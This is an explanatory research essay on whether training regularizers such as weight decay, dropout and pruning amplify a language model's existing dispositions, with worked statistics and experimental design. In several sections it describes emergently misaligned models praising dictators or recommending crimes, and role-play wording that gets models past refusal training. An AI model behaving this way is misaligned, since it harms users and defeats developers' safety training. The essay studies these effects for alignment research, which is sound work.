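# When generic regularizers amplify whatever disposition a model already has

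## What generic regularizers do, and what amplifying a disposition would mean

A generic regularizer limits or perturbs an AI model's training or weights without regard to the content of the model's behaviour. Common examples are weight decay, dropout, random noise, early stopping and pruning. Engineers use them to steady training, to improve accuracy on new data, or to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. But they act on the same weights that produce a model's honest and harmful answers, so they can also change its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. They might push every model the same way, or they might push each model further in whatever direction it already leaned, which would make them much harder to use safely.

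### Weights, training and adapters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set the strength of each connection between the network's units. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output matches an example. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the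 move.

Developers train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalises others. A model usually learns to decline dangerous requests at this later stage, so its refusals depend on a fairly small amount of training added to a very large amount.

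Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the developer has to store a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, so that the adapted model uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training updates B. A square matrix 12,288 wide, a size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while an adapter of rank 2 (B is two columns wide, A two rows tall) holds 49,152. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and run the result like any other model.

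### The five interventions

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, the update is

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − η · g

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step removes a thousandth of the weight. A weight that the training data never push on would fall to about 37% of its original size after a thousand steps, while one that they push on steadily settles where the push and the shrinkage balance. Under plain gradient descent, the same update follows from adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the L2 penalty of classical statistics, which was meant to stop a model from memorising its training examples. Researchers disagree about whether weight decay still does this. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*,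 D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argue that it is never useful as an explicit regularizer, and that in large language models, which see most of their data only once, it works like a change to the learning rate. So "regularizer" is best read as the name of an operation, without assuming what effect it has.

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's internal units on each training example. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced the method, dropping each hidden unit with probability 0.5 so that no unit could rely on any other particular unit being present. After training, the model runs with all its units on. According to *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019), dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty for linear regression, but a theoretical justification for deep networks "remains elusive".

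Noise injection adds small random numbers to the weights or to the signals that pass between layers. It overlaps with dropout, which *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) treats as one way of adding noise to hidden units.

Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, typically when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. It limits the number of updates without changing the updates themselves. In practice, this limits how far the weights move from their values at the start of training.

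Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and the share set to zero is the model's sparsity. The simplest rule removes the weights that are smallest in magnitude. Other rules also use the size of each weight's inputs, so they can keep a small weight whose inputs are large.

Weight decay, dropout and early stopping work only while a model is training. Engineers usually prune a finished model, and they can add noise at either time. The timing matters because training can undo a regularizer's mistakes. If weight decay shrinks a weight the model needs to fit the training examples, the next gradient update enlarges it again. If someone deletes a weight from a finished model, it stays at zero unless more training follows, even if it was important. An intervention on a finished model also can't teach it anything new. It can only change the balance among things the model has already learned.

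### Dispositions and partial alignment

A disposition is a model's measurable tendency to behave one way rather than another over a stated set of prompts. Researchers also call this a "propensity". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses that word for systematic tendencies such as bias, risk aversion or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and distinguishes them from capabilities. A model that can write malware but almost never does so on request has the capability without the disposition.

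The definition includes the words "over a stated set of prompts" because a tendency is usually measured by counting how often it shows up across a collection of prompts, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that the resulting rate is sensitive to the mix of situations in the collection. *EigenBench* (2025) scored the value alignment of five language models, each under five different instructions about what character to adopt. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model for the other 21%. Models do seem to have dispositions that persist across prompts, but a change of prompt can easily outweigh them.

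A partially aligned model behaves as intended in most situations but not in others. A standard example is a model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests but grants the same requests when the user wraps them in a role-play. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested a range of models on 440 unsafe requests, first in plain wording and then reworded in 20 ways, including as role-play. Vicuna-7b, a small open chat model, refused 65% of the plain requests and 46% of the role-play versions. Mistral-7b's refusal rate fell from 33% to 3%. One likely reason for such gaps is that refusal training works against overtly malicious prompts but can fail when the user hides the intent in an innocent-looking context, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains.

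Not every model has this gap. Of the eight models that *SORRY-Bench* tested on reworded requests, six complied with more of them in role-play, one showed no change, and Llama-3-8b complied with slightly fewer. *PsychoSafe* (2026) also found less compliance under role-play wording than under plain wording in the model it tested. Researchers therefore have to test each model for its weak spots rather than assume them.

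A model can also refuse more requests without being better aligned. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models fictional characters to play and found that, at the start of a conversation, the models followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than they did without a character. A regularizer that raised refusals on every kind of request would make a model more cautious, and perhaps less useful, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

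### Four things a regularizer could do to a disposition

Suppose someone applies a generic regularizer to Vicuna-7b, which starts with those refusal rates of 65% in plain wording and 46% in role-play. A refusal rate of 50% counts as neutral here, since the model then refuses as often as it complies. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate each outcome.

| Outcome | What happens to the disposition | Plain wording (65% before) | Role-play (46% before) |
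|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | It moves away from the neutral point, in the direction it already leaned | 80% | 42% |
| Shift | It moves in one direction, whatever the starting point | 75% | 56% |
| Preservation | It stays where it was | 65% | 46% |
| Erosion | It moves back toward the neutral point, or toward an earlier default | 58% | 48% |

The experimenter chooses the neutral point, and that choice can change the result. The amplifier in the table doubles the model's distance from 50%. Doubling its distance from 40% instead would have raised both refusal rates, which in this one model would look just like a shift toward safety. Erosion can similarly look like a shift toward harm. If the base model refused almost nothing and the regularizer weakens the later safety training, both rates fall, and results from Vicuna alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

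Which of the four it is matters because a developer could apply a regularizer that reliably shifted models toward safety without knowing whether a model was good or bad, or where its weak spots lay. With an amplifier, the developer needs to know this in advance, because it improves a model that already behaves well and worsens one that behaves badly. In a partially aligned model, it strengthens both the good and the bad behavior.

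An ordinary safety test could easily miss the damage. If nine in ten test prompts were in plain wording and one in ten was a role-play, the amplifier in the table would raise Vicuna's overall refusal rate from about 63% to about 76%. The developer would report a safer model, even though it had become easier to misuse through role-play.

The question came from work on pruning, which deletes weights from a model. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned three trained chat models and found that the model that was safest beforehand gained the most resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The least safe model gained no resistance. This only partly supports amplification, which should have made that model worse.

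### Emergent misalignment

To see what a regularizer does to a bad disposition, experimenters need a model that has one, preferably of known origin. They can create one by inducing emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 such examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment went away, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

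Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets has the same result. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank first.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour, both the prompts and the bad content must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the change must not be just a loss of competence. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice and gives more of it doesn't qualify. The paper also distinguishes emergent misalignment from the older finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A model with weakened refusals goes along with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned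 one may produce harm that nobody asked for.

These models are partially aligned, since most of their answers remain acceptable. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48.

Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation, which are that fine-tuning strengthens an existing misaligned persona, that the model learns the intent implied by the data, or that the cause lies in the training process. The persona explanation has direct experimental support. OpenAI found an internal activity pattern that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding to this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits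 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar set of directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand, which also suggests that the model's earlier state matters.

The effect is easy to undo, at least in the case OpenAI tested. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code brought the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment on OpenAI's questions. If the persona account is right, such a model has both a well-behaved default and a misaligned persona, and brief fine-tuning determines which one prevails. A generic regularizer could then, in principle, strengthen either one.

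## How to test for amplification

A test for amplification needs at least two models, one well behaved and one badly behaved, because an improvement in the first alone could be either amplification or a shift toward safety. A sound experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, a fixed set of prompts and a neutral point before seeing any results.
2. Find or make starting models on both sides of the neutral point that differ in disposition and in as little else as possible.
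3. Copy each starting model. Apply the regularizer to some copies at several strengths, leave one copy alone, and do random damage of similar size to another.
4. Measure the behaviour twice before the intervention and once after it, along with coherence and general capability.
5. Keep the results for every prompt, and repeat each condition with several random seeds.
6. Fit the equation given below, first to the models and then to the individual prompts.

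### Choosing models and controls

Two chat models from different companies are a poor pair to compare because they differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could explain why they respond differently to pruning. It is better to make the starting models from one recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did something close to this by varying the AI-related text in a model's training data, and found the least misalignment when synthetic text about aligned AI was present throughout pretraining. The prompt also has to stay fixed, because one such model chose misaligned answers 12.8% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions for answering, and 5.9% when it also called the model helpful, honest and harmless.

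Because copies of one model start out the same, copying each starting model also avoids a puzzle that Frederic Lord posed in 1967. When treated and untreated groups start out different, comparing their average changes can give a very different answer from comparing the final scores of members who had the same starting score (Tennant, 2023).

The design needs random damage as a control because any large disturbance might change a model's answers, and without the control an experimenter would credit that change to the regularizer. Sometimes random damage has little effect on the behaviour being tested. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal direction that governs how often a model declines to answer, and pushing equally hard in random directions produced no clear change. But in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026),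 which studied models that grade text, random disturbances lowered the grades in all 20 runs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some larger Qwen models drifted toward English under random disturbances.

The damage also has to be of comparable size, which can be hard to arrange. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) matched random noise to compression methods by KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. At the median, the noise still changed the model's top choice 14% more often than compression did.

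If the regularizer acts during training, one copy of the model should go through the same training without it, because training can shift a disposition even when the data look harmless. In *Position* (2026), models were fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, and 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned in one case and 4.5% in the other, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular animals drifted in no consistent direction during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference.

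The untouched copy is still necessary, because training can shift both of the models being compared. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on short passages and scored its support for animal welfare. Both trained models scored below the original, although emotion words seem to have helped, since passages with them gave a score of 0.656 and passages without them 0.485.

If a regularizer appears to leave a disposition unchanged, the experimenter has to show that the test could have detected a change. *PRISM* (2026) checked this by removing a model's internal refusal direction, which raised compliance by 28.6 percentage points. When the same check failed on a Qwen model, the paper treated its results for that model as only descriptive.

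Researchers usually discard incoherent answers before computing a misalignment rate, so a loss of coherence can raise the rate even if the model gives no more misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) discards them, and a common rule, which *Position* uses, counts an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it above 50 out of 100 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned and that heavy noise turns 40 of the good ones into gibberish. The reported rate rises from 20% to 33%, because 20 of the remaining 60 answers are misaligned. Reporting misaligned answers as a share of all answers, alongside the filtered rate, exposes this. The exact cut-offs may matter less, since Domingues and colleagues tried fifteen combinations and found that the ranking of models barely changed.

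Testing a regularizer at only one strength can also mislead. Light pruning might amplify a disposition, while heavy pruning might damage the model so much that its answers become close to random and the disposition erodes. An experimenter who tested only heavy pruning would report erosion and miss the effect of the lighter pruning that engineers use.

### Separating amplification from a shift

Percentages are awkward for comparing models, because a rise from 50% to 55% is a small change while a rise from 94% to 99% removes most of the remaining failures. The logit puts them on a more even scale. If p is the rate of a behaviour, then logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The test fits a straight line on this scale:

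logit(p after) = a + b · logit(p before)

The models have moved apart if b is above 1, which is amplification, and closer together if b is below 1, which is erosion. A nonzero a is a shift, which moves every model the same distance in the same direction. If a is 0 and b is 1, nothing has changed. The table applies the equation to the refusal rates of a safe model and an unsafe one, with 50% as the neutral point.

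| a | b | Safe model, 90% before | Unsafe model, 10% before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 94.6% | 5.4% | Amplification |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.7% | 15.5% | Shift |
| 0 | 0.7 | 82.3% | 17.7% | Erosion |

Now suppose the safe model's refusal rate rises from 90% to 95% and the unsafe model's from 10% to 12%. This is mostly a shift, even though the safe model gained more. Solving the equation for these two models gives b ≈ 1.12 and a ≈ 0.48. On the logit scale, the safe model rose by 0.75, of which 0.48 came from the shift and 0.27 from amplification. The unsafe model also rose, because the shift of 0.48 outweighed an amplification of 0.27 in the other direction. With these values, only a model that started below about 2% would get worse, so a developer could use such a regularizer with much less worry than a true amplifier. The pruning result of Hasan and colleagues, in which the safest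 model gained most and the least safe gained nothing, needs the same analysis before anyone calls it amplification.

Other ways of scoring the change can mislead in either direction. In percentage points, the pure shift in the table looks like erosion, because the unsafe model gained more (5.5 against 3.7). Domingues and colleagues instead divide each rise in misalignment by the room left above the base model's rate, which is sensible for their purpose, since one of their base models already behaved deceptively about 70% of the time. Applied to the refusal rates here, that method makes the same shift look like amplification, because the safe model gained 37% of its available room and the unsafe model 6%.

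The line always fits two models exactly, so judging its error requires more data points. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) fitted a comparable line to many components inside Llama-3.1-8B, before and after the model was trained to follow instructions. The components that carry a user's stated opinion gave a slope of 1.33, and the paper concluded that this training had amplified them. It also found that the ten strongest of these components in the trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. This is weaker evidence, because choosing the strongest components after training favours those that happened to grow.

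When a model refuses every prompt or none, the logit computed from raw counts is infinite. A mixed-effects logistic model avoids this by working on the individual answers. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) used one to analyse 72 separately trained models, with an adjustment for each test item and another for each training run. Leaving out such adjustments makes the result look too certain, because ten answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) similarly warns about a test that treats repeated samples as independent. Training runs also vary considerably. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, three runs of the same insecure-code fine-tuning, differing only in random seed, gave misalignment rates of 1.75%, 2.75% and 4.25%.

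### Why change and starting score are correlated anyway

Plotting each model's change against its starting score can mislead, because the change equals the final score minus the starting score, so the starting score appears on both axes. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, and Oldham described it in 1962. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) shows that if the scores before and after are unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between starting score and change is −0.71. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs had reported that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest pressure, and the pattern disappeared under better analysis. In an experiment on regularizers, the same artefact would look like strong erosion. It could also affect a reported correlation between a model's initial alignment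 and the damage that later fine-tuning does.

Comparing such a correlation with zero can even reverse the conclusion. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, examined 47 gum lesions treated by surgery. Deeper lesions seemed to shrink by a larger percentage, with a correlation of 0.35, significantly different from zero. But if depth had made no difference, the expected correlation would have been 0.63. The observed value was significantly lower, so the deeper lesions had shrunk by a smaller percentage.

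The same problem arises in AI research when both axes of a plot subtract the same baseline. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on other models' answers and tested whether it came to resemble those models. It plotted the other model's score against the fine-tuned model's score, after subtracting Llama's original score from each. Even if the three sets of scores were unrelated, this plot would give a correlation of 0.5 when they had equal spread. The paper reports correlations of 0.90 and 0.71 for two of the models that supplied answers, and 0.38 for a third, which it treats as no better than chance.

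Oldham's remedy was to compare the change with the average of the scores before and after. This works when coupling is the only problem, which Tu and Gilthorpe later confirmed, according to *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean* (Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues, 2020). The logit equation avoids coupling more directly because it relates the final score to the starting score without computing a change.

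However, it doesn't avoid regression to the mean. A measured score is partly luck, so a model that scored unusually high the first time will probably score a little lower the next time, even if it hasn't changed. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) works out the size of the effect. If R is the share of the variation in measured starting scores that reflects real differences, the measured slope is the true slope b multiplied by R. An intervention that does nothing therefore gives an expected slope of R instead of 1. For human blood pressure, R is about 0.69.

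For language models, R depends mainly on how many answers the experimenter samples. Suppose the true logits of a set of prompts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers each prompt ten times. Sampling noise then adds about 0.4 to the true variance of 1, so R is about 0.71. A regularizer that did nothing would seem to have b = 0.71, and a real amplifier with b = 1.3 would seem to have b = 0.93, which looks like mild erosion. With 200 answers per prompt, R rises to about 0.98 and this bias nearly disappears.

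An experimenter could estimate R by measuring twice before the intervention, then correct the measured slope by dividing it by R. Fontanari and Santos advise against relying on this kind of correction in small samples. In their simulations, it roughly doubled the variance of the estimate with 100 subjects and became unstable below 50. They prefer to compare the uncorrected slope with the value that noise alone would produce. AI researchers have an advantage over the biologists Fontanari and Santos were writing for, because they can question an unchanged model as often as their budget allows.

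Noise usually hides amplification, but selecting models by their scores can make it appear where there is none. Beggs and colleagues simulated a weight-loss programme that admitted only people with a body mass index of at least 30 and helped everyone equally. The spread of the participants' scores still grew from 2.4 to 3.3, and Oldham's method detected a difference in effect in every simulation. When the programme did bring people's weights closer together, the method indicated that they had moved apart. Comparing the participants with an untreated group selected in the same way brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. An experimenter who picks models for their high safety scores runs the same risk, but can measure the untouched copy again at the end and use it as the untreated group.

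### Ceilings, averages and the neutral point

A test has a ceiling when many models reach its top score. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, simulated stroke patients who all improved by about 40 points on a scale that ends at 66. Patients who started high reached the top of the scale, so those who started low seemed to improve more. Similarly, a uniform shift toward safety can look like erosion if the safest model already refuses every test prompt. Oldham's method doesn't detect this, and neither does the logit equation, since it can't recover differences that the test didn't record. Harder prompts can reveal those differences. Goldsmith and colleagues also found that a constant gain with a ceiling predicted real patients' results less well than a gain that depended on the starting score.

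Averages can hide amplification. If a partially aligned model refuses half of the test prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, an amplifier with b = 1.3 moves these rates to 94.6% and 5.4%, but the average stays at 50%. Fitting the equation to individual prompts reveals the change, provided each prompt has enough answers to keep R close to 1. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar effect in compressed models, where at least 5% of answers had changed although overall accuracy had changed by 2% or less. Tests of pruned safety-trained models need the same prompt-by-prompt check.

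The wording of the prompts can also cause opposite movements. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) challenged models' answers in different ways. When the user stated a contrary opinion, one model was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. When the user only expressed doubt, it was 17.5 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Pooling the two wordings would have made the model seem about equally likely to abandon either kind of answer.

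The choice of neutral point doesn't affect b, but it determines whether the same b predicts a rise or a fall in a particular model's misalignment. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on their selected questions. With a neutral point of 50%, that counts as leaning toward good behaviour, and an amplifier with b = 1.3 and a = 0 would cut the rate to about 14%. If the regularizer instead left a rate of 5% unchanged, the same b would imply a ≈ 0.88, and misalignment would rise to about 28%. An experimenter should therefore report the rate at which the fitted line predicts no change, along with a and b.

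Starting models exactly at the neutral point can't help estimate b, because their logit is zero and multiplying it has no effect. A related problem arises in research on whether image and data classifiers exaggerate the bias in their training data. *DPA* (2024) showed that an established measure of bias amplification always gives zero when the training data are balanced, however biased the model's predictions become. Even a valid reading of zero means only that the model is as biased as its data, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out. Likewise, a regularizer with b = 1 and a = 0 leaves a badly behaved model as bad as it was.

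## Predicting the effect from what each regularizer shrinks first

In simple models, we can calculate in advance whether a regularizer will amplify a disposition. Weight decay and early stopping most strongly shrink the parts of a model that the training data support weakly. The disposition grows if those parts were suppressing it, and weakens or even reverses if they were producing it.

### How much of each weight survives

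Near the value w* that best fits the training data, the loss for a single weight w is roughly a parabola:

loss(w) = loss(w*) + (h/2)(w − w*)²

The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises as w moves away from w*. In linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features, h is the average squared size of the feature that w multiplies. A feature that appears in every training example therefore has 100 times the curvature of an equally large feature that appears in one example in a hundred. High curvature means the data support the weight well, because many predictions would get worse without it.

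An L2 penalty of strength α adds (α/2)w² to the loss. At the new minimum, the pull toward w* balances the pull toward zero, so h(w − w*) + αw = 0, which gives

w = h/(h + α) · w*

The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* extends this to many weights by finding fixed combinations of weights, called directions, whose curvatures don't interact. Along a direction with curvature h, the penalty keeps the fraction h/(h + α) of the solution. With α = 1, it keeps 99% where the curvature is 100 and 1% where the curvature is 0.01.

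Early stopping favours the same directions, because gradient descent fits them first. With a learning rate of η, each step covers a fraction ηh of the remaining distance to w*. If w starts at zero and ηh is below 1, then after t steps

w = [1 − (1 − ηh)^t] · w*

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, for linear regression with very small steps, the expected squared error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under an L2 penalty of strength 1/(ηt). *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that early stopping, under any learning-rate schedule, amounts to an L2-type penalty with a different strength in each direction. With η = 0.05 and 20 steps, that strength is about 0.56 where the curvature is 1 and about 0.00001 where it is 10. Early stopping can therefore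 separate strong directions from weak ones more sharply than an ordinary L2 penalty does.

### When shrinkage amplifies and when it reverses

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a prompt, measured as a logit, is the sum of two learned contributions. One pushes toward refusal and has a curvature of 10, and the other pushes toward compliance and has a curvature of 1. An L2 penalty with α = 1 keeps 10/11 of the strongly supported refusal contribution and half of the weakly supported compliance contribution. The table applies these fractions to a model that leans slightly toward refusal and one that leans slightly toward compliance.

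| Model | | Strong support (h = 10) | Weak support (h = 1) | Net logit | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward refusal | Before | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 55% |
| | After | +0.91 | −0.40 | +0.51 | 62% |
| Leans toward compliance | Before | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| | After | +0.91 | −0.60 | +0.31 | 58% |

The penalty amplified the refusing model's disposition and reversed the complying model's. In both models, it favoured the best-supported direction, which can differ from the direction of the model's current behaviour. The formula doesn't ensure that this direction is good. If all the signs were switched, the same penalty would move a model from −0.2 to −0.51, amplifying a harmful disposition.

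Early stopping gives similar results. After 20 steps with η = 0.05, the first model is at +0.49 and the second at +0.23. If training continues, the second model leans toward refusal through step 34 and toward compliance from step 35 on, once the weakly supported contribution outweighs the other.

Amplification needs fairly particular conditions. If the strongly supported contribution stays at +1.0 and α at 1, the outcome depends on the size of the weak contribution opposing it:

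| Size of the opposing contribution | Effect on the net disposition |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Erosion |
| 0.18 to 1.0 | Amplification |
| 1.0 to 1.82 | Reversal |
| Above 1.82 | Erosion |

If both contributions push the same way, the penalty can only erode the disposition, since it shrinks both.

The effect also depends on the strength of the penalty. The refusing model's net logit peaks at about +0.57 when α is near 2.5, returns to +0.2 when α reaches 35, and then fades toward zero. For the complying model, an α below about 0.23 weakens the lean toward compliance, and a larger α reverses it.

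Fitting the before-and-after logit equation to these two models gives b = 0.5 and a ≈ 0.41. That is erosion combined with a shift toward refusal, even though one of the models became more extreme. If the two contributions vary independently across models, the expected b is a weighted average of the fractions kept, which is always below 1. For b to exceed 1, the weak contributions must systematically oppose the strong ones. For instance, if the weak contribution were always −0.8 times the strong one, b would be about 2.5. So this theory predicts that weight decay amplifies dispositions only in models where a well-supported tendency competes with weaker exceptions to it.

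A partially aligned model might fit that description if it generally refuses harmful requests but has learned from a few examples to make an exception for role-play. But support also depends on which data the model is training on when the regularizer acts. If a developer fine-tunes a chat model on data with no harmful requests, the loss may have almost no curvature along the directions responsible for refusals. Weight decay would then shrink those directions with little resistance, however much support they had in earlier training.

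### Why weight decay can delete weak components entirely

The fraction h/(h + α) gets small but never reaches zero. Weight decay can still remove a component completely when a network multiplies two trained matrices. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens, multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, and a value matrix by a projection matrix.

The reason is easiest to see with single numbers. Let w = uv, with penalty (α/2)(u² + v²). For a given w, the penalty is smallest when u and v both have size √|w|, which makes it α|w|. An L2 penalty on the two factors therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product. A squared penalty on w would push less as w approaches zero, but an absolute-value penalty pushes equally hard throughout, so it can shrink a weak weight to exactly zero.

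*Regularization for Deep Learning* shows that an absolute-value penalty subtracts α/h from the size of a weight instead of multiplying it by a fraction. If each contribution in the worked example shrank this way, the penalty would remove the refusing model's weak contribution and leave that model at +0.9. The complying model would end at +0.7, so the reversal would also be larger than before.

For matrices, the counterpart of absolute size is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the matrix's components. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that an L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices has the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The two penalties also become equal exponentially fast during training, if the steps are very small and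 the weights stay bounded. Weight decay can therefore start favouring fewer components long before training ends.

The result has been worked out exactly for a two-layer linear network with standardised, uncorrelated inputs. The penalty subtracts a fixed threshold from every singular value and sets those below the threshold to zero. If the singular values are 3 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6, they become 2.4 and 0. With the same penalty on a single matrix, both would be divided by 1.6, giving about 1.88 and 0.31, so the larger would still be six times the smaller.

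Networks with nonlinear units can lose a signal in the same abrupt way. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2017) analysed a two-layer network learning to output 1 for one input and 0 for a blank input. Once the penalty strength exceeds half the length of the input vector, the best weights are all zero, so the network gives the same output for both inputs.

A LoRA adapter is also a product of two trained matrices, so weight decay on both should act as a nuclear-norm penalty on the change that fine-tuning makes, and remove the weakest components of that change first. This would help if those components hold a harmful exception that the model learned from a few bad examples, but hurt if they hold a safety behaviour that the developer included only a few examples of.

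The predicted deletion occurs in real language models, but the usual settings may cause little of it. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and measured the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total. A decay coefficient of 0.1, a common default, reduced that share noticeably compared with no decay. They also found that the paired matrices in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were close to the balanced state in which the two penalties agree.

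However, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that the same default left the attention matrices of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with nearly all their components. Raising the coefficient to 1.0 roughly halved the measure for the query-key product but barely changed it for the value-projection product. The default coefficient had different effects in these two experiments, so a prediction about a particular model should start from its measured singular values.

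### How noise, dropout and pruning differ

Adding noise to a model's inputs during training comes closest to an L2 penalty. Bishop showed in 1995 that, when the noise is small, it has the same effect as a form of Tikhonov regularization, the general family to which L2 penalties belong. The lecture slides by Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, give the extra term as

ν × average of ‖∇ŷ(x)‖²

where ν is the variance of the noise and ∇ŷ(x) is the rate at which the model's output changes with its input. Noise therefore penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input. In a linear model that sensitivity is just the weights, so the term becomes νw². Noise with a variance of 1, added to two features whose own variances are 10 and 1, would keep 10/11 of one weight and half of the other, exactly as in the worked example. The noise drowns out the feature that varies little.

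The formula applies only to noise added during training. It gives no reason for noise added to a finished model to spare well-supported directions.

Dropout also adds noise, but scales it to the signal, which changes what it shrinks. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) found that randomly removing input features in linear regression acts like an L2 penalty applied after rescaling all the features to the same size. A rare feature has low curvature but also gets a proportionally smaller penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and dropout removes each one with probability q, every weight therefore keeps the same fraction of its value, 1 − q. With q = 0.5, the two models in the worked example go from +0.2 to +0.1 and from −0.2 to −0.1, so their dispositions shrink evenly and are neither amplified nor reversed.

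The results change for logistic regression, which predicts a probability. Wager and colleagues approximate the dropout penalty there as

½ · q/(1 − q) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that example, and wⱼ is the feature's weight. When a feature is absent from an example, xᵢⱼ is zero and its weight costs nothing there. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only 0.01 for one of 99%, so confident predictions cost less too. A rare feature can therefore keep a large weight if the model is confident whenever the feature appears.

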